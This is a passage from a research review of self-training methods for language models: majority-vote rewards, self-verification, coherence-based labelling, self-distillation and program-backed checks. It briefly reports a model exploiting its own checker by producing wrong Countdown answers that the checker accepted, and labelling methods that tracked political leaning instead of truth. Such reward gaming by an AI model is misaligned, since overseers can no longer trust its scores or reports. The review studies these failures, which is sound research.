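| 2,560 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The kind of mistake in the labels matters more than almost anything else when training uses thousands of questions, but it hardly matters with eight, because there are too few mistakes to cancel or reinforce each other.

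Gradients from real majority-vote errors were nearly unrelated across questions. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment of true-label gradients was about 0.022 for questions with a correct majority and 0.007 for those with a wrong one. For gradients from the wrong majority labels, it was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. One wrong answer may come from a dropped minus sign and another from a miscounted case, and reinforcing one mistake needn't make the other more likely.

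### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

To separate the number of mistakes from their direction, the researchers took true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. In one version they flipped rewards at random. In the other they applied the same rule to every question, flipping the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine with true-label update, random flips | Cosine with true-label update, shared rule |
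|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Figures are estimates for a very large batch.)

Randomly flipping up to 30% of the rewards left the direction of the model's update intact. If a reward *r* has a probability ε of flipping, its average value becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. The added ε is the same for every rollout, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group average. At 30%, the model takes a step 40% as long in the same direction, plus noise that averages out. Under the shared rule, the same number of flips taught the model to prefer short responses on every question, and at 30% this preference outweighed the true signal.

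The cosine also fell short for rewards that favour one kind of response on every question. For self-certainty, it was 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the shortfall on Qwen2.5-7B came from response length, since controlling for length raised the cosine to 0.96. This may help explain why the original Intuitor settings failed so quickly on a 7-billion-parameter model that already tended to write too much.

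These cosines describe the direction of one update, and the effects of corrupted labels vary more over full training runs. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), test accuracy stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% of labels corrupted. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flips on 30% of questions. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses when 20–30% of annotations were incorrect, and finds no safe level of error. Random errors can therefore harm a full training run, though they do much less damage than one would expect from how many there are.

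Training experiments also support the distinction between random and shared errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used sums of decimal numbers, where the researchers could control which rewards were wrong. Random errors delayed learning but led to similar final accuracy. Consistently rewarding a recognisable kind of wrong answer made accuracy level off or collapse. However, consistently refusing to reward correct answers written in English only delayed learning, which suggests that shared errors do more harm when they reward wrong answers than when they deny reward to correct ones.

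### True labels still end ahead

If the two kinds of update point the same way, training on votes might produce the same model as training on true answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* tested this by training two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, one on votes and one on true answers, using the same questions in the same order, with 256 questions per step.

After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by similar amounts, 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26.2 with true-label training. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 rollouts differed much more, rising from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true-label training. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting, while training on true labels also changed which answers won the vote.

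Some wrong majority answers became correct after training. This was measured on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, which the model had not trained on apart from one exact copy. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of them before training, and 13 of those (20%) had a correct majority afterwards, compared with about 7% from drawing a fresh set of rollouts alone. Only 3 of the 68 correct majorities became wrong, fewer than expected by chance.

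Small errors that persist from step to step may explain part of the remaining gap. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true-label updates. The errors were nearly unrelated, but they still accumulated slightly faster than errors in random directions would have. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly close the gap, which suggests that incomplete cancellation within each batch was no longer the main problem.

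Errors can also become shared later in training. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed majority-vote training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one of the five models whose first update had pointed in almost exactly the same direction as an update from true labels. Like the model that collapsed on DAPO, it drifted towards answering 1 to every question. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. By then, the wrong labels all encouraged the same behaviour, so their effects could no longer cancel out.

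Fixing the labels in advance, as in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, can prevent this drift but may weaken the training signal. At step 20, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* relabelled the trained model's rollouts with the original model's majority answers. These labels were almost as accurate as fresh labels (33% correct compared with 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the true-label update, while fresh labels delivered 98%.

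### Do the two sets of measurements conflict?

Lin and colleagues found that models got worse at far more questions than they learned to answer, whereas *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports more repairs than losses. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups trained their models and which questions they examined.

| | Lin and colleagues | *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* |
|---|---|---|
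| Questions per step | 8 | 256 |
| Practice on each question | 30 times on MATH-500, 60 on AIME | About once at most |
| Questions examined afterwards | The practised ones | Almost entirely unpractised ones |
| Models trained | One Llama and two Qwen models | Qwen3-4B-Base |

Batch size changes how much a question's own label matters. With eight questions in a batch, the share of the change in a question's output that came from its own gradient rose to 3% for Qwen3-4B-Base, 10% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 30% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The Llama model was also harmed most in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. They list a mini-batch size of 1, which suggests that each parameter update used a single question, with no others to offset a wrong label within that update.

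He and colleagues found that the number of questions per update can strongly affect whether training collapses. With 64 questions per step, majority-vote training collapsed within 20 steps when they updated the model on one question at a time, and was most stable when they used all 64 in one update. They attribute the collapse to rewards going out of date as the model changes between updates, so the result doesn't show that isolated wrong labels caused it.

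Mistakes can accumulate when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly. If a wrong answer wins the vote on a question 30 times, all 30 updates push the model towards it, and errors from other questions don't cancel that push. In the large-batch experiment, 26 steps of 256 questions used fewer than 7,000 of about 29,000 available problems, so the model rarely trained on the same wrong label twice. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* itself predicts problems when a model revisits questions until their errors build up.

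Both patterns appeared in the run by He and colleagues on 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong. The model became fixed on wrong answers to the questions it practised, as expected from the extinction window, while its accuracy on other questions rose, as in the large-batch experiment. The two findings are compatible because the extinction window mainly concerns repeatedly practised questions and the large-batch result mainly concerns new ones.

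Model strength matters too. Lin and colleagues trained all three models on MATH-500 with the same batch size and number of repetitions, yet the share of degraded problems ranged from 0.8% to 53.8%. On AIME 2025, Wang and colleagues found that majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 6.1% to 17.4% but collapsed with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 0.3%.

Although weak, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still made its first update in the right direction, as one of the five models whose majority-vote and true-label updates matched. But its correct signals were less aligned across questions, so it needed a batch of about 66 before the shared signal outweighed the parts specific to each question, compared with 37 for Qwen3-4B-Base. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that Llama learned corrupted labels almost as fast as correct ones, which would make repeated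 training on a wrong label especially harmful.

Neither group trained the same model both on small batches of repeated questions and on large batches of new ones, so it is unclear how much of the damage to Llama came from the batch size, how much from repetition and how much from the model itself.

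## Comparisons between models: is there a minimum competence?

In experiments by Lin and colleagues, a weak Llama model got worse at more than half of the MATH-500 problems it practised, while a stronger Qwen model got worse at fewer than 1%. This fits the claim that self-judgement works only above some minimum competence. To test the claim fairly, researchers need an ability they can measure before training, such as how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

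### Measuring self-judgement

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability with the generation-verification gap. A model answers a question many times, judges each answer, and discards the ones it judges to be wrong. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. For a generator f and a verifier g,

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

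Here J is the average score on the task, which is accuracy when answers are either right or wrong. The verifier g gives each answer a score u_g, and w turns that score into a weight, usually 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it. Reweighting the answers of the generator f by these weights gives f[w(u_g)]. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones. 64% of the kept answers are right, so the gap is 24 percentage points. More generally, if the model is right with probability p, and accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones,

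gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The gap is positive whenever a is larger than b, however rarely the model is right. Majority voting, by contrast, works only if the correct answer is more common than any single mistake. The gap is still small when p is close to 0 or 1, because the model then has hardly any correct answers to keep or hardly any wrong ones to discard. With the same a and b, the gap is 1.6 points for a model that is right 1% of the time and 0.6 points for one that is right 99% of the time.

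Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which is the gain on each question divided by the largest possible gain, averaged over questions. In the example, the largest possible gain is 60 points, so the relative gap is 40%.

### Larger models and larger gaps

Song and colleagues measured the gap on GSM8K for 21 models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, the newest from 2024. These were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model gave 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. In one version, the model wrote a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept answers that scored at least 8.

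| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.4 | 12.2% |

With this method, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute. It rose with model size in every family, apart from one dip among the Qwen-1.5 models. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

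A model's relative gap can rise with its accuracy even if its judgement does not improve. If a model always accepted 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, its relative gap would be 14% at an accuracy of 10% and 57% at an accuracy of 80%. Part of the trend may therefore come from larger models being right more often.

A more direct test had one model judge another's answers. The gap grew with a larger verifier and shrank with a larger generator, when the other model was held fixed. Song and colleagues attribute the shrinking to stronger models making mistakes that are harder to detect. So how well a learner needs to judge depends on how subtle its mistakes are, and a model that improves may need to become a better judge as well.

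Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, and give Llama-2 7B and the half-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 as examples. Their detailed results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, whose gap was negative in six of eight verification settings. Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap in seven of the eight, reaching 4.6 points, and Llama-2 7B never had a negative one. The smallest models mostly had small gaps on GSM8K, but there was no clear cutoff below which the gap disappeared.

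The way a model judges its answers can matter more than its size. Qwen-1.5 7B gained 7.4 points when it labelled answers correct or incorrect without explaining why and kept the best-rated fifth, while the larger and more accurate Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points with the same method. When the models instead wrote justifications and gave scores, both gained slightly less than 2 points.

### Sudoku, trivia and repeated rounds

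Song and colleagues tested the models on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Most models gained nothing from judging their own solutions, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, but 25.8% of the solutions it kept were right. Accuracy rose from 1.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1 70B and by about 1 point for Qwen-1.5 72B. Size alone was not enough, since Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B gained nothing.

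Song and colleagues suggest that during pre-training, the models had probably seen many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku. If so, a task that is easy to verify in principle can still be hard for a particular model to verify. Models can also learn to check their work better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to verify its answers improved them about as much as training it to generate them.

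On trivia, nearly all the gaps were close to zero or negative, even for models that answered more than 40% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so checking an answer adds little.

In the same study, repeating the cycle of answering, judging and fine-tuning reduced the gap on GSM8K almost to zero within two or three rounds for four Qwen-1.5 models with between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The larger models did not keep improving for longer than the smaller ones. In the first round, the two smaller models gained more than the gap could account for, because fine-tuning also taught them to format their answers as required.

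The answers also became less varied. With repeated rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. The researchers avoided this decline by filtering the answers using the true solutions. The decline still occurred when the 72-billion-parameter model judged the answers, because even this better judge approved some wrong ones, and the smaller model settled on some of those mistakes.

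### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Newer measurements complicate the result for trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to control how often a model had seen each one. They fine-tuned eight models from four families on sentences stating these facts. At intervals, they asked the models to supply each fact and to judge whether a proposed answer was right.

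The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. At some points in training, they recognised right answers far more often than chance but produced almost none. The gap usually disappeared with more training, though one small model, Phi-4 Mini, still had it at the end.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which they asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both supply and recognise widely reported facts. They could recognise but not supply some less well-known ones, and could do neither for the most obscure. They did not fully manage both for the lottery numbers from any year.

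These results do not directly contradict those of Song and colleagues, who had the models judge only their own answers. If a model can recognise a fact but never produces it, filtering its answers won't help, because none of them is right. An average over thousands of trivia questions also mixes facts at all three stages.

Recognition can also fail after a model has learned to give the right answer. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one. In those cases, they could not have used their own judgement to choose which answer to reinforce.

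### How long self-training lasts

He et al. compare models by how long they can train on their own majority votes before collapsing. They define the model collapse step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose reward matches the one they would have received if graded against the correct answer. It is close to zero when nearly every rollout is wrong but still rewarded.

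He and colleagues measured the collapse step for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. With settings chosen to make collapse happen quickly, the models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 when trained separately with correct answers. The collapse step predicted those gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts and in one. Measuring it also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with correct answers.

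He et al. say the measure needs no correct answers, but their definition of reward accuracy uses them. A practitioner without an answer key would need a substitute, such as the point at which nearly all of a model's rollouts agree on each question.

The collapse step is useful for choosing a model to train with true labels, but it is weak evidence for a minimum competence. It measures how self-training turned out, so using it to explain why self-training succeeded would be circular. The seven values also form two clusters, 14 to 22 and 112 to 195. A strong correlation could come mostly from the gap between the clusters, which might reflect different training data across model families.

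Comparisons within a model family hold more factors constant. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a reward accuracy near zero by step 200, while a version fine-tuned on the reasoning of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while Tulu, a fine-tuned version, improved at first and collapsed later. Fine-tuning helped in both families, but a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion parameters lasted much longer than a Llama base model with 8 billion.

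Within a family, larger models did not take longer to collapse either. Qwen3-1.7B remained stable for longer than Qwen3-4B, and the 3-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models adapt faster to wrong rewards.

### New skill or better formatting?

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen models with three rewards for certainty. Base models generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined. An instruction-tuned model, already trained to follow requests, mostly got worse from the start. A model with extra mathematical training kept improving. The table shows the models' accuracy on MATH-500 with self-certainty as the reward.

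| Model | Before training | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |

The timing depended on the reward as well as the model. Qwen3-4B, another base model, got worse on MATH-500 when the reward was self-certainty, but rose from 59.1% to 79.8% over 60 steps when the reward was low token entropy.

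Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between base and instruction-tuned models to how varied their outputs are before training. To test this, they averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model improved substantially, while a blend with 20% improved little or not at all. But blending also changes how well a model follows instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that variety was the cause.

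He et al. found that base models had more varied outputs than fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. Both findings can be true, because a model with varied outputs has more to gain from becoming consistent but may not keep that gain.

Qwen2.5-3B's early gain came almost entirely from putting its answers in the required format. Zhang and colleagues counted its right and wrong answers on MATH-500 separately from whether the answers followed that format.

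| Step | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 |

The benchmark gives credit only for right answers in the correct format. After 20 steps the model got credit for 28 more answers, even though its total number of right answers, in any format, fell from 291 to 289. By step 40 the total had fallen to 261, while the benchmark score was still slightly above its starting level. Zhang and colleagues give the final total as 235, but in their breakdown 235 is the number of wrong answers. The model did get worse at mathematics, though by less than they state.

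Better formatting probably also explains why the mathematical model rose from 26.5% to 74.2% on the much easier GSM8K questions in 20 steps. It is less likely to explain all of the gains from majority voting, because a model's single answers after training can be more accurate than its majority votes were before. Poor formatting should have little effect on a large vote, which can still count the properly formatted answers. The comparison between single answers and votes used problems the model had trained on, so it is not evidence of a general new skill.

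### Labels that support one another

In June 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere reported a method, Internal Coherence Maximization, that works well on some tasks unrelated to mathematics (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*). The method looks for a set of labels that make sense together, instead of taking a separate vote on each question.

Suppose the task is to label a list of claims as true or false. For each claim, the model sees all the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to this claim's label. The label set gets the score

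U = α·P − I

P is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, I is the number of logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. For example, it is a contradiction to label two solutions to the same problem true when they reach different answers. P is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises. The penalty for contradictions helps rule out trivial patterns, such as labelling everything true.

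The search begins with eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time and fixes any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck too early. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels. Because the search can change earlier labels, accuracy fell only moderately even when all eight starting labels were wrong.

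The method performed as well as training on true labels, both at judging solutions to GSM8K problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It did better than training on human labels on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time, and the method reached 80%, the same as training on true labels.

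Model strength also mattered on TruthfulQA, where the method did somewhat worse than true labels with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but about equally well with the 70-billion-parameter version.

Wen and colleagues then used the method to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses. It was 75.0% accurate on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's high-quality human labels. They trained one assistant with each reward model, and a separate Anthropic reward model scored the assistant trained without human labels higher in 60% of comparisons. Both assistants were far behind the released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer.

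The method failed on a task that the researchers had designed to be impossible. They secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, then asked Llama 70B which poem was better. The model did no better than chance. It could presumably have found the word "sun", but it had no way to tell that this was the criterion. A learner can therefore have all the skill a task requires and still be unable to judge its attempts, because it lacks the criterion for success.

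A model can judge by the wrong feature even when the instructions are clear. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind, including one that needs less compute than Internal Coherence Maximization and produces labels about as accurate. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

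In another test, the model labelled public statements as true or false. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. These labels could still be consistent with one another, because political leaning is also a pattern the model can recognise. Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, and found that the methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the mathematics. Someone without true labels could easily miss such failures.

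### Model, task or question?

Comparisons between models cannot isolate the effect of competence, because models that differ in competence also differ in other ways. Larger models in a family usually have more pre-training as well as more parameters. Qwen and Llama models learned from different data, and He and colleagues mention concerns that some models may already have seen benchmark problems. Zhang and colleagues tested only Qwen models. Comparing a few families can show that self-training works better for some models than others, but not how much of the difference comes from general ability and how much from having seen similar material.

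Comparing tasks for the same model removes some of these differences. Qwen-2 7B could usefully filter its answers to GSM8K but not its Sudoku solutions. Qwen-2 72B could usefully filter both, but it gained almost nothing from filtering on trivia, even though it was right far more often there than on Sudoku. No single model size or level of accuracy separates the cases where self-judgement helped from those where it didn't.

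Even a single task is too broad a category for defining a minimum competence, because the same model can be unable to recognise one fact, able to recognise but not supply another, and able to do both for a third. The mathematical condition for majority voting also applies to individual questions. When He and colleagues trained the same model on single problems with the same reward, the outcome depended mainly on whether the model's most confident answer was right.

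Minimum competence is therefore best defined separately for each question, given a model and a way of judging answers. Calling a model competent enough for a task means that it meets the condition on enough of the task's questions. That share still matters, because training on one question also changes the model's answers to others.

The same reasoning suggests that self-training helps most on questions a model sometimes answers correctly. The model can't reinforce right answers it never gives, and it has nothing to gain on questions it always gets right. Between these extremes, practice can help if the model's way of judging answers favours the right one. A stronger model can stay in this range by moving on to harder questions, as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 did with Sudoku, but its judgement is likely to be least reliable on those questions.

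## Experiments that add a separate check

Models tend to judge their own answers least reliably on the questions that are hardest for them, so several research groups have added checks that depend less on the model's own judgment. A check is independent of an answer if it can reject that answer no matter how often the model gives it. Majority voting has none of this independence, a second reading by the same model has a little, and a program that computes the answer from scratch has more.

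### Training on unchecked answers

In April 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple tried the extreme case, training a model on its own answers without checking whether they were correct. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, they had the model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and fine-tuned it on those solutions. They didn't run the programs, take votes or measure confidence, and they removed only empty answers and one-line stubs.

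| Model | Sampling temperature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1 | 74.4 |

(Scores are percentages of problems solved in one attempt on LiveCodeBench v6.)

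This test has only 131 problems, but all six models also improved on an older set of 374. Self-training often makes a model's answers less varied, but that did not happen here. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's chance of solving a hard problem at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

A model that trains on ordinary samples of its own text should hardly change, because its probabilities already match those samples on average. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the sampling temperature, *T*. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. For most models, they also excluded the least likely tokens. For the two Qwen instruct models, they kept at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, then narrowed these to the most likely ones that together held 80%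 of the probability.

They argue that this affects two kinds of position in a program differently. At a "lock", only one token makes sense, such as a variable name that has to match an earlier one. The cut-off removes most of the wrong tokens, and training moves their probability to the right one. At a "fork", several tokens could lead to a good program, such as one that begins a loop and one that begins a recursive call. Several of these survive the cut-off, and a high temperature makes their probabilities more equal. In a simplified simulation, the probability of the right token at a lock rose from 75% to 95%, while five options remained at a fork.

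Changing the original model's temperature cannot protect the locks and widen the forks at the same time, because one setting applies to every position. Lowering it protects the locks but narrows the forks, while raising it widens the forks but leaves the locks less protected. When the researchers tried a range of temperatures on the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

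They also trained this model on samples drawn at a temperature of 2 with no cut-off. About 62% of the samples contained no usable code, and some began as Python and turned into gibberish in several languages. The model's score still rose from 42.4% to 48.1%. The higher score is the best of 100 combinations of training length and test temperature, all scored on the benchmark itself, but 62 of the 100 beat the original model.

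The locks and forks may not fully explain this last result. By the paper's theory, a model that fitted those samples perfectly would behave like the original model at a different temperature, and changing the temperature had helped very little. But the experiment makes it unlikely that the model improved by training on correct programs. Simple self-distillation never selects answers for correctness, so its success is little evidence of whether a model can judge its own answers. It shows that a model may be able to write better programs than it usually does.

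Despite the gain, the smaller models got worse at other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell scripts. The two 30-billion-parameter models performed about as well as before outside competitive programming.

### When the model filters its own answers

A month later, Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, reported that training on unfiltered solutions could make a model worse at programming. In their method, a model writes eight solutions to each question and checks each one in three ways. It first guesses the question from the solution alone and compares its guess with the real question, which catches solutions to the wrong problem. It then looks for factual or logical errors, and finally judges whether the solution is complete and correct. It repeats each check five times and rejects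 the solution if it fails even once. For each question, fine-tuning uses the first solution that passes every check.

| Test of Qwen3-4B | Before | Unfiltered training | Filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mixed subjects) | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
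| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |

(Figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.)

Filtering beat unfiltered training on every test. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 16.7 points in mathematics, but this is the sum of the gains on two tests, which average 8.4. Some of the advantage may also be due to chance. With three repeats of each check instead of five, the AIME score was only 61.0%, lower than with no filter. The two filters are so similar that the eight-point difference between them is hard to explain except by noise on a 30-question exam.

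When the model was asked only whether each solution was correct, again five times, the average gain in mathematics was 4.9 points instead of 8.4. Asking the same model several different questions about a solution seems to catch more mistakes than repeating one question. It would still miss any mistake that the model makes both when solving and when checking.

The conflict with Apple's result is narrower than it first looks. Unfiltered training helped Lee and Liang's model in mathematics and science, and on the two programming tests it cost only 2.1 and 1.1 points. Several differences in setup could account for a loss of that size:

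- **Sampling.** Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8 and a looser cut-off, which kept the tokens that made up 95% of the probability. Below a temperature of 1, training makes the leading token more dominant at forks as well as at locks.
- **Amount of training.** They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on up to 256,000 examples, counting repeats, with a peak learning rate of 0.00002. The Apple team used 80,000 examples for its 4-billion-parameter instruct model and 9,600 for the thinking model, with a quarter of that learning rate.
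- **Testing.** The Apple team changed the sampling settings after training, for instance from a temperature of 0.7 to 1.1 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Lee and Liang chose when to stop training by using a separate, older set of programming problems.
- **Models and questions.** The two groups used different releases of Qwen3-4B. The Apple team's problems all came from competitive programming, while Lee and Liang's also included puzzles about writing the shortest possible program.

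Sampling is the most plausible cause, since Apple's proposed mechanism depends on it, but it can't be the only one. The Apple team also sampled from Llama at 0.8, though with a tighter cut-off, and Llama improved by 3.5 points. Heavier training on unchecked programs could also have caused the damage. The obvious test would be for each group to try the other's settings on its own model, but neither did.

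### A puzzle that is easy to check

In Countdown, the player combines a few numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 3, 5, 8 and 20 can make 95, as (8 − 3) × 20 − 5. Finding such an expression may require searching through many possibilities, since four numbers, the four basic operations and brackets allow up to 7,680 expressions, although many are equivalent. Checking a proposed expression takes only three small calculations and confirming that it uses the right numbers.

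He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 of these puzzles. The model wrote an expression, then was prompted again to judge whether the expression was correct, and that answer served as the reward. A separate program tracked how many expressions were actually correct. Both models reached higher accuracy on unseen puzzles with this reward than with a confidence reward, the kind that had led to collapse in longer training.

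Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped. He and colleagues think the model had started to exploit its own checker by producing wrong expressions that the checker accepted. But the share of truly correct expressions kept rising, and reward accuracy recovered and settled above 50%.

Reward accuracy above 50% is weak evidence of good checking, because a checker that accepted everything would exceed 50% once more than half of the expressions were right. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from better solving rather than better checking. The steady rise in correct expressions is stronger evidence that the model was learning.

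The method also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with one wording of the checking prompt but not with another. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, starting above 60% accuracy and finishing above 80%. The arithmetic was equally simple in each case, so the base model probably had trouble carrying out the check as asked. Song and colleagues had found a similar weakness with Sudoku.

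He and colleagues classify this as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether an expression is correct. In practice, the model does the arithmetic and reports the result, so the reward depends on the model's own judgment of whether its expression is correct.

### Votes backed by a program

The March 2026 paper *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* moves part of the check outside the model. A second language model, specialised in code, reads the question and one rollout, then writes a short Python program to calculate the answer. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout counts as several votes instead of one, and five works well. Suppose 30 rollouts agree on a wrong answer and 20 on the right one, and the check passes 2 of the wrong rollouts and 10 of the right ones. The wrong answer then gets 38 votes and the right one gets 60, so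 the pseudo-label changes from wrong to right.

The method beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks. The researchers also measured the separate contributions of the second model and the program, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024.

| How the votes were weighted | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 15.8 |
| The model being trained writes the checking program | 16.7 |
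| A second model with 1.5 billion parameters judges, without running code | 18.3 |
| The same second model writes a program and runs it | 20.8 |
| A second model with 7 billion parameters writes a program and runs it | 21.7 |

(Figures are percentages.)

Half of the five-point gain comes from the second model's assessment and half from running the code, but the exact split is uncertain because five points on a 30-question exam is only one and a half questions. For two other models, a program written by the model being trained worked almost as well as one written by a separate model.

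The paper reports that false majorities become much more common as problems get harder. Within MATH-500, the check also helped more on harder problems, adding 0.2 points on the easiest of five levels and 2 points on the hardest. But checking changed the winning answer for 12.9% of the labels on MATH-500 and only 5.4% on the harder AIME. If AIME had more false majorities, the check probably left most of them in place.

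Fewer than 40% of the rollouts that the check approved had the right answer. The check could still help because approved rollouts were correct more often than the models' rollouts overall. Giving approved rollouts extra votes worked better than discarding every rollout that failed, because the check also rejected many correct ones.

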